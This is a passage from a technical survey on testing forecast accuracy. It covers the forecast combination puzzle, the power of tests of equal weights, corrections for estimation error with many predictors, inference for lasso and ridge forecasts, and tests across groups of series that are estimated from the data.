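$$\tfrac12\left(X + \sqrt{P/R}\,\mathcal M_{\eta\gamma}Z\right)'\mathcal M_{\eta\eta}^{-1}\left(X + \sqrt{P/R}\,\mathcal M_{\eta\gamma}Z\right).$$
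4. Repeat step 3 many times. For a 5% test, reject the benchmark if $P$ times the average loss difference exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

The simulated quantity corresponds to the first squared distance in the parabola formula. The second can only lower the statistic, so leaving it out makes the test conservative. For example, if there are two models with known parameters and the best combination has an MSE of 0.84, the critical value is $0.84 \times 3.84 \approx 3.2$. With 100 forecasts, estimated weights would have to lower the MSE by more than 0.032 for the test to reject equal weights.

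### The simulated power

Frazier and colleagues tested the method on a series like the one above, using half of each sample for estimation. To measure size, they used coefficients of 0.400 and −0.407, which put the best weight very close to one half. To measure power, they changed the second coefficient to −0.45. The table gives rejection rates for 5% tests with squared error. The last row gives the rates for a simple $t$-test of whether the estimated weight differs from one half.

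| Test | Size, $T$ = 1,000 | Size, $T$ = 5,000 | Power, $T$ = 1,000 | Power, $T$ = 2,000 | Power, $T$ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Simulated critical values | 2.0% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 30.4% | 65.5% |
| $t$-test of the weight | 3.5% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 54.5% |

The difference between 1% and 65% is large, but the effect to be detected is tiny. When the second coefficient is −0.45, the best weight is about 0.42, and using equal weights instead raises the MSE by only about 0.2%.

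The figures for the standard test also look too low. A rough calculation from the properties of this series gives the $t$-test a power of about 58% at $T = 5{,}000$, close to the simulated 54.5%. It gives a Diebold–Mariano test about 30% if the standard error is computed from the loss differences. Such a test should also reject a true null hypothesis 2% or 3% of the time, rather than never. The near-zero rates therefore seem to come partly from a standard error that doesn't shrink with the gap. With one that does, the new test would still be about twice as powerful as the standard test, rather than sixty-five times.

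When the log score replaced squared error, the new test's size was between 4.4% and 5.3%, and its power at $T = 5{,}000$ was 69%. The $t$-test was unreliable with the log score, rejecting a supposedly true hypothesis 17% of the time at $T = 1{,}000$ and 55% at $T = 5{,}000$. The increase with sample size suggests that the best weight in that design isn't quite one half, or that the standard error is wrong.

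Frazier and colleagues do not recommend their test for general use, because they do not know whether a more powerful one exists. They compare it with the $t$-test, but not with Clark and West's adjusted test or the encompassing tests for nested models, which address nearly the same problem.

### How many forecasts a test needs

The problem is hard even with a correct standard error. In the previous section's example, with error variances of 1.0 and 1.2, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.6, and using it instead of equal weights lowered the MSE only from 0.85 to 0.84.

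Suppose a researcher knows the best weight and only has to show that it beats one half. If the errors are normal and independent over time, the loss difference has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.84 + 2 \times 0.1^4} \approx 0.184.$$

A one-sided 5% test has 50% power when the mean is 1.645 standard errors above zero. This requires

$$P \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.184}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 915$$

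forecasts, or nearly 230 years of quarterly data. For 80% power, the researcher would need about 2,100.

For small gaps, the number needed for 50% power is approximately

$$P \approx 10.8 \times \frac{\text{MSE}(\eta^*)}{D\,(\eta^* - \tfrac12)^2}.$$

The fraction is the break-even sample from the previous section, the number of periods a forecaster needs before estimated weights beat equal weights on average. Showing that the best weights are better than equal weights therefore takes about eleven times as many forecasts as the forecaster needs to benefit from estimating them. In this example, a forecaster with 200 or 400 past periods should use estimated weights, but comparing MSEs over that many periods would probably not show a significant improvement.

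The Clark–West adjustment doubles the average difference, from 0.01 to 0.02, and barely changes the standard deviation, so the researcher needs only about a quarter as many forecasts. The table gives the number of forecasts needed for 50% power in this example and in two variations on it from the previous section.

| Case | Best weight | Break-even estimation sample | Forecasts needed, comparing MSEs | Forecasts needed, Clark–West |
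|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variances 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.60 | 84 | 915 | 233 |
| Error variances 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.78 | 7 | 76 | 23 |
| First case with a shared shock of variance 4 | 0.60 | 484 | 5,240 | 1,315 |

These calculations leave out error in the estimated weights and models, so they are optimistic. They broadly agree with another simulation by Frazier and colleagues, in which the best weight was 0.25. There, the standard test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations, with half the observations held out.

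Low power therefore explains only part of the puzzle. It can explain why studies find no significant difference, but not why estimated weights often have the higher MSE, because a lack of power doesn't make the better of two methods score worse on average.

### Does one-step combination solve the puzzle?

Frazier and colleagues prove that a one-step combination will have a lower held-out loss than either a two-step combination or equal weights, with probability approaching 1. They conclude that one-step estimation avoids the puzzle wherever it is feasible, and they repeat in the abstract of the October 2023 version of *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the low power "can be completely avoided".

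The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Minimizing the combined loss over every parameter must give a limiting loss at least as low as minimizing it over the weights alone. If the limits differ, the difference stays the same as the sample grows, while estimation error disappears. The theorem thus gives one-step combination a fixed advantage, whereas the theorem on two-step tests lets the advantage of estimated weights shrink. If both advantages were fixed, the tests would eventually detect both.

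The size of the improvement matters more here than the number of estimation steps. In the series with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4, one-step estimation lowers the MSE from 1.12 to 1.00, and a researcher would need only about 94 forecasts for a 50% chance of detecting that difference. The improvement is so large because only the one-step combination contains the true model.

In their main empirical example, Frazier and colleagues used two standard models of changing volatility to forecast the distribution of daily S&P 500 returns. They estimated the combinations on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and evaluated them on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019.

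| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, two-step | 3.3481 |
| Estimated weights, two-step | 3.3459 |
| One-step | 3.3596 |

They describe these scores as averages over the estimation sample, which can't be right. The estimated weights maximize the score in that sample, so equal weights couldn't do better there. The figures are presumably for the evaluation sample.

The test of equal weights against estimated two-step weights had a $p$-value of 0.83. The estimated weights scored lower, so the test did not miss a real improvement for lack of power. The tests of the two-step combinations against the one-step combination had $p$-values of about 0.00006 for equal weights and 0.000000000007 for estimated weights. The one-step combination's advantage over equal weights is 0.0115, or about 1.2% more density on a typical day. With fifteen years of daily data, chance in the evaluation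 period is unlikely to explain this advantage. The result still depends on a single pair of models and a single estimation sample.

### Many models, short samples and surveys

The evidence for one-step combination comes from settings that suit it. The simulations and applications by both groups use two models and samples of hundreds or thousands of observations. Macroeconomists often have dozens of forecasts to combine and fewer than 200 quarters of data.

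With simple regressions, one-step combination amounts to putting every predictor into one large regression. Suppose a forecaster has 73 predictors, the largest number that Stock and Watson used for a country, and 120 quarters for estimation. If the predictors are normally distributed and unrelated, estimating all the coefficients together raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about

$$\frac{73}{120 - 73 - 1} \approx 1.6,$$

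so the MSE is more than two and a half times its minimum. Averaging 73 separate regressions gives up some information but avoids most of this cost. The theorem doesn't cover the problem, because it keeps the number of parameters fixed while the sample grows without limit. With many models, Elliott and Liao also argue, the best weights and equal weights would often give similar results even without estimation error, which leaves little for estimated weights to gain.

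One-step combination is also impossible for survey forecasts, since the researcher has no models to estimate. Equal weights do well for surveys too, so two-step estimation of models can't be the whole explanation. Frazier and colleagues discuss a related case, in which stock market volatility is forecast from its own averages over past days, weeks and months. Earlier research had found that equal weights did about as well as estimated ones in this case, although forecasters had no models to estimate before choosing the weights. Frazier and colleagues reply that volatility is an estimate, computed from returns within each day, and that computing it counts as a first step. This stretches the idea of two-step estimation a long way, and the argument doesn't easily apply to surveys.

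Independent evidence is scarce. The studies by Zischke's and Frazier's groups share three authors. In a Monash thesis, *Sampling Variability and Estimated Forecast Combinations*, Covey (2023) also found that a new way of producing combinations was more accurate than the traditional one, but Covey is one of Frazier's co-authors. In May 2026, EconPapers listed *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* only as a working paper, with one citation.

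### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on the puzzle has mostly kept the two-step method and tried to estimate the weights less noisily. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, mention Frazier and colleagues' explanation but take a different approach. They regress the simple average's errors on each forecast's deviation from that average. A forecast gets extra weight if it tends to lie above the average when the average is too low. Penalties on the size of the coefficients keep the combination close to equal weights unless the data clearly favour a change.

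Lee and Lee applied this to five US macroeconomic series and 119 forecasts, each from a regression on one predictor. They used 120 months to estimate the models, the next 480 to estimate the weights and the last 120, ending in 2019, for evaluation. Estimating 118 free weights from 480 months without a penalty would raise the MSE by about a third, by the formula applied above to 73 predictors. They report significant improvements on the simple average, so forecasters can sometimes beat equal weights without estimating the models and weights together. But Lee and Lee had 40 years of data for the weights, which few forecasters have.

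Feng and colleagues also move estimated weights towards equal weights. They compute the best weights in one period and use a later period to choose how far to move them. They applied the method to forecasts of the US equity premium (the return on shares above that on Treasury bills) from 13 predictors, for 1996 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, it beat the historical average return, with an MSE up to 5.4% lower, even in cases where both equal weights and fully estimated weights did worse than that average. At horizons of 12 and 24 months, versions of estimated weights did best. When they extended the data to 2024, the method kept its one-month advantage, but the gains were generally smaller.

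Elliott's argument that equal weights should do relatively better at longer horizons depends on how much of the outcome is unpredictable, so this pattern may not contradict it. Feng and colleagues forecast the average return over the whole horizon, and averaging over 12 or 24 months removes much of the monthly noise. The results fit Elliott's argument if the unpredictable share is smaller at long horizons for this series, and they suggest that forecasters should look at predictability instead of using the horizon as a rule of thumb.

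*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) addresses errors in combined forecasts that persist from one period to the next. If a combined forecast was too low last quarter, the next may well be too low again, so the forecaster can add part of the last error to the new forecast. For the simple average of forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, adding about half of the last error was a robust starting point and often improved accuracy materially. If the last forecast was known to be 0.4 percentage points too low, the forecaster would raise the next one by 0.2. The study also estimates the combination weights together with the persistence of the errors. With this correction, estimated weights that had performed poorly became competitive. Some of their earlier failures may therefore have come from persistent errors that the usual method of choosing weights ignores.

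## Forecasts from machine learning: 2007 to 2026

Lee and Lee used a penalty to limit the weights on 119 forecasts. Forecasters use similar penalties to estimate models with hundreds of predictors. Such models can violate two of West's assumptions, that the number of parameters is fixed and that the estimates are approximately normal.

The lasso, a common penalised estimator, can break both. It minimises the average squared error plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, so the method works even with more predictors than observations. But an estimate that is often exactly zero isn't normally distributed, and the penalty biases the other estimates towards zero.

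### Many predictors

In 2007, Anatolyev relaxed the first assumption but kept least squares and the fixed scheme. The number of predictors, $m$, grows with $R$ and $P$, but more slowly.

In the earlier example with $m$ unrelated predictors, estimation adds about $m\sigma^2/R$ to the MSE, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. Measured in standard errors, the addition is

$$\frac{m\sqrt P}{\sqrt2\,R}.$$

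With $R = P = 200$, this is 0.1 for two predictors and 0.8 for 16.

Anatolyev proved that when $F = 0$, the average loss is still approximately normal with the usual variance, but its centre shifts. The shift approaches a constant if $Pm^2/R^2$ does. If that ratio goes to zero, estimation error becomes negligible, as in West's theory. If it grows without limit, estimation error dominates the chance variation in the evaluation sample.

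The correction for a test about the MSE is to subtract an estimate of the shift:

$$t = \frac{\text{MSE} - \text{hypothesized value} - m\hat\sigma^2/R}{\text{standard error}}.$$

The next table shows how often a two-sided 5% test rejected a true hypothesis in Anatolyev's simulations.

| $R$ | $P$ | Predictors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 2 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 200 | 16 | 17.0% | 8.4% |
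| 200 | 200 | 32 | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| 300 | 100 | 16 | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 16 | 57.8% | 19.2% |

The correction removes most of the excess rejections. It removes too few with 32 predictors, partly because estimation error then adds $32/167 \approx 0.19$ to the MSE (for $\sigma^2 = 1$), while the formula subtracts only $32/200 = 0.16$. Estimation error also makes the squared errors more variable.

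When two least-squares models are compared, their shifts partly cancel, so the researcher subtracts only the difference, $(m_2\hat\sigma_2^2 - m_1\hat\sigma_1^2)/R$. Anatolyev compared two models of monthly changes in US housing starts, an autoregression with three coefficients and a regression with 24 coefficients on series from across the economy. With about 209 months in each sample, the uncorrected statistic was 2.69 against the larger model, and the corrected one was 1.40. With $R = 313$ and $P = 105$, the two statistics were 3.88 and 3.21. Anatolyev trusted the second pair more, because the correction is unreliable when $Pm^2/R^2$ is large, and concluded that the larger model was less accurate.

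Like the Clark–West adjustment, this correction removes the loss of accuracy from estimating extra coefficients, so it suits only questions about limiting parameter values. The larger model did worse even though Anatolyev chose its predictors using the full sample, which gave it an unfair advantage.

If $F$ is not zero, West's correction still works, but a low $P/R$ does not justify omitting it when there are many predictors. In one simulation, Anatolyev set $R = 2{,}000$ and $P = 100$, with predictors that were correlated with the regression error. The uncorrected test rejected a true hypothesis 5.3% of the time with two predictors and 15.0% of the time with 32. West's correction reduced the rate with 32 predictors to 6.2%.

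### Sampling error and estimation risk

*Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, by Juan Carlos Escanciano and Ricardo Parra, relaxes both assumptions. Its theory covers any learner (an estimation method such as the lasso or a neural network) whose forecasts approach their limit quickly enough. It assumes the fixed scheme, stationary data and a finite $\pi$.

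Let $\hat\beta$ be the learner's estimates and $\beta^*$ their limiting values. Escanciano and Parra split the statistic into two parts:

$$\sqrt P\,\big(\bar f - Ef(\beta^*)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t\big[f_t(\beta^*) - Ef(\beta^*)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_t\big[f_t(\hat\beta) - f_t(\beta^*)\big]}_{\text{estimation risk}}.$$

The sampling error is what the Diebold–Mariano standard error measures. An ordinary test of population-level accuracy works if the estimation risk goes to zero.

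For squared error, let $e_t$ be the forecast error at the limiting parameters and $g_t$ the amount by which estimation moves the forecast. Each term in the estimation risk is then

$$(e_t - g_t)^2 - e_t^2 = g_t^2 - 2e_tg_t.$$

Let $r^2$ be the average of $g_t^2$ over the evaluation sample. If the errors are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and unrelated to the predictors, then given the predictors and the estimates, the estimation risk has mean $\sqrt P\,r^2$ and variance $4\sigma^2r^2$. The variance goes to zero for any learner whose forecasts converge, but the mean does so only if $r^2$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt P$, which Escanciano and Parra call a fast rate.

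When $P$ and $R$ grow in proportion, the typical gap $r$ has to shrink faster than $R^{-1/4}$. Least squares with a few predictors meets this requirement easily, because its gap shrinks like $R^{-1/2}$. With $m$ predictors, $r^2$ is about $m\sigma^2/R$, so the requirement becomes $m\sqrt P/R \to 0$, which is Anatolyev's condition for the shift to vanish.

The theory also requires $F = 0$, which usually holds when the forecaster trains and judges the model with the same loss. Otherwise the estimation risk contains a term of order $\sqrt P\,r$, which vanishes only if the gap itself shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt P$. The gap generally shrinks more slowly than that for learners with many parameters. Escanciano and Parra expect the estimation risk to grow without limit in this case. Their simulations support this, but they offer no proof or correction. So a researcher who trains a lasso on squared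 error and judges it by absolute error shouldn't rely on the ordinary test if the errors are skewed.

### The lasso

Suppose that $s$ out of $p$ candidate predictors are useful. If the predictors are not too strongly correlated with one another, the lasso's $r^2$ is of order $s\log p/R$. With $P$ proportional to $R$, the fast-rate condition is then

$$\frac{s\log p}{\sqrt R} \to 0.$$

The number of candidate predictors, $p$, matters much less than the number of useful ones, because multiplying $p$ by ten adds only 2.3 to its logarithm.

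Under weaker conditions, $r^2$ may shrink only like $\sqrt{\log p/R}$. The mean of the estimation risk then stays away from zero unless $P$ is small relative to $R$. Escanciano and Parra use a known lower bound to show that every estimator has this problem for some values of the coefficients.

They simulated the lasso with independent predictors, shocks of variance 1 and as many candidate predictors as observations in the whole sample. The useful coefficients alternated between 1 and −1. The table shows how often a 95% interval (the held-out MSE plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the expected squared error at the limiting parameters. The "implied" columns come from a rough calculation that assumes the penalty pulls each useful coefficient towards zero by $\sqrt{\log p/R}$ and ignores all other estimation error.

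| Useful predictors | Total observations | $P = R$ | Implied | $P = R/4$ | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 81% | 93.6% | 93% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 83.6% | 86% | 94.4% | 94% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 89.6% | 91% | 95.2% | 94% |
| 18 | 2,000 | 8.6% | 14% | 78.4% | 77% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 0% | 37.4% | 40% |

The calculation is close in every row, so the pull towards zero seems to cause most of the failure. More data help when the number of useful predictors stays at five, but not when it rises to 50. Strong correlation between predictors has a similar effect. In a design with 15 useful predictors that were all highly correlated, coverage at $P = R$ fell from 46.6% with 1,000 observations to 0.4% with 6,000.

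Escanciano and Parra recommend using 80% of the data for estimation and 20% for evaluation, so $P = R/4$. A longer estimation sample reduces $r^2$, and a shorter evaluation sample reduces the $\sqrt P$ that multiplies it. But the shorter evaluation sample also reduces precision. With 1,000 observations, the interval is about 1.6 times as wide as with an equal split. The recommendation also conflicts with the advice for nested least-squares models, where a long evaluation sample gives the most power.

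### When an ordinary test is valid

The intervals in the table fail to cover the loss of the model with the limiting coefficients, which nobody can use because those coefficients are unknown. Many users of machine learning want to know how well their trained model will forecast. Given the estimates, the held-out errors in these simulations are independent draws from one distribution, so the same interval should cover the trained model's expected loss about 95% of the time, at either split and however slowly the lasso estimates converge. This conclusion would apply only to that trained model. Giacomini and White's theory applies to the method as a whole, retrained on a rolling window, and it doesn't require the estimates to converge either.

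The fast-rate condition matters for a researcher who wants to know how accurate a set of predictors could be with unlimited data, but it can be hard to check. For neural networks that forecast yes-or-no outcomes, Escanciano and Parra require the best forecasting function to be very smooth. Roughly, it must have more derivatives than the network has inputs, and still more if the data are correlated over time, which a researcher with 20 inputs has little chance of verifying.

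Escanciano and Parra present their result as a justification for comparing learners, but it does not cover one common kind of comparison, between learners whose forecasts converge to the same limit. For example, ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, while the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. If the penalties fade as the sample grows, both can approach the same best linear forecast. Their loss difference and its variance are then zero at the limiting parameters, as with nested models, so the ordinary test, which requires different limiting forecasts, does not apply.

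Clark and West's test for a benchmark of zero does not need a fast rate. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known in advance predicts the series, so the best forecast is always zero. Under this hypothesis, the product of the outcome and any forecast averages zero, however badly the forecaster estimated the model. The test relies on this product, and Escanciano and Parra extend it to penalised models. They use ridge because the lasso might set every coefficient to zero, which would make the statistic zero divided by zero.

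The ridge model had more than 500 predictors, built from 30 lags and their powers and products. In simulations with changing volatility, a test at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis between 4.4% and 6.2% of the time. An equal sample split generally gave the test more power than an 80–20 split in these simulations. The test was less powerful than a standard autocorrelation test when the dependence was linear, but it could detect a non-linear pattern that the standard test almost always missed.

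The ridge test rejected unpredictability at the 5% level for three of 12 exchange-rate series with an equal split. With an 80–20 split, it did so for only one of those three, the pound against the Canadian dollar at one-minute intervals.

### Groups of series and a second split

Machine-learning contests often cover many series, and a method may do well on some groups of series and badly on others. A researcher who doesn't know the groups in advance can estimate them with K-means, an algorithm that groups series with similar average loss differences. But if they then test the groups on the same data, they will find differences that the grouping created.

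Suppose two methods are equally accurate on 80 unrelated series, so that each series' average loss difference is noise with a standard error of 1. Splitting the series into a high half and a low half by these differences gives group averages of about 0.8 and −0.8. A researcher who treats the groups as known would calculate a standard error of 0.16 for each average and conclude that both are five standard errors from zero.

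In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026) compare two remedies. Like Giacomini and White, they compare forecasting methods rather than models.

Their simpler remedy splits the evaluation sample again. The researcher estimates the groups from the first 20% of the forecast periods, leaves a short gap, and tests on the rest. With 200 periods, 154 remain for the test.

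The alternative, selective inference, uses every period both to form the groups and to test them. To compare two groups, the researcher finds which sizes of the gap between them would have led K-means to the same grouping. The $p$-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, given that the gap is one of those sizes. This standard can be demanding. If the grouping would have changed for any gap below 4.8 standard errors, an observed gap of 5.0 has a $p$-value of about 0.36. Akgün and colleagues then combine the results for all pairs of groups with a test of overall accuracy.

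The simulations used 80 series in three groups. In the last three rows of the table, the methods differ in accuracy within each group but are equally accurate overall. The figures are rejection rates for tests at the 5% level.

| Expected loss differences in the three groups | Periods | Groups known | Groups estimated, no correction | Second split | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 50 | 6.1% | 99.9% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
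| All zero | 200 | 4.6% | 100% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| −0.15, −0.10, 0.125 | 200 | 99.4% | 100% | 16.8% | 6.1% |
| −0.30, −0.20, 0.25 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 88.8% | 18.2% |
| −0.60, −0.40, 0.50 | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.9% |

Not knowing the groups greatly reduces power. In the third row, the test with known groups almost always detects the difference, and neither remedy often does. Splitting still did much better than the other remedy. Inoue and Kilian, and later Hansen and Timmermann, found that splitting wastes power, but they compared it with a full-sample test that already had the correct size. Here the full-sample test has to discard information to correct for using the data twice. A less noisy covariance estimate narrows the gap considerably, raising the selective test's 47.9% to 91.8%.

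The split test has two weaknesses, one of which appears when the methods' relative accuracy changes over time. Akgün and colleagues simulated loss differences that changed sign halfway through, so that the methods were equally accurate on average over the whole period. A test that used the first half for grouping rejected equal accuracy up to 94.9% of the time, while the selective test in the table rejected it between 2.0% and 7.6% of the time. The split test's rejections are errors if the question is about the whole period, but they are correct for a forecaster choosing a method now, because the methods did differ in the second half.

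The split test's other weakness is that its result can depend on where the sample is split. Akgün and colleagues compared 13 methods with a first-order autoregression, using monthly forecasts of 86 exchange rates from 2004 to 2023. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the test's $p$-value was 0.11 when the first 10% of the months determined the groups, 0.51 with 20%, and below 0.005 with 30%.

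Without a correction, the grouped test rejected equal accuracy for all 13 methods. The selective test rejected it mostly where overall accuracy differed. Boosted trees and support vector machines were significantly less accurate overall than the autoregression.

Grouping the currencies did add information about the no-change forecast, which Meese and Rogoff had found hard to beat. The no-change forecast was less accurate than the autoregression on average, but slightly more accurate for a group of 68 currencies that included the euro, the yen and the pound. Its large losses came from a few managed or steadily depreciating currencies, above all Nicaragua's, because it ignores their drift.
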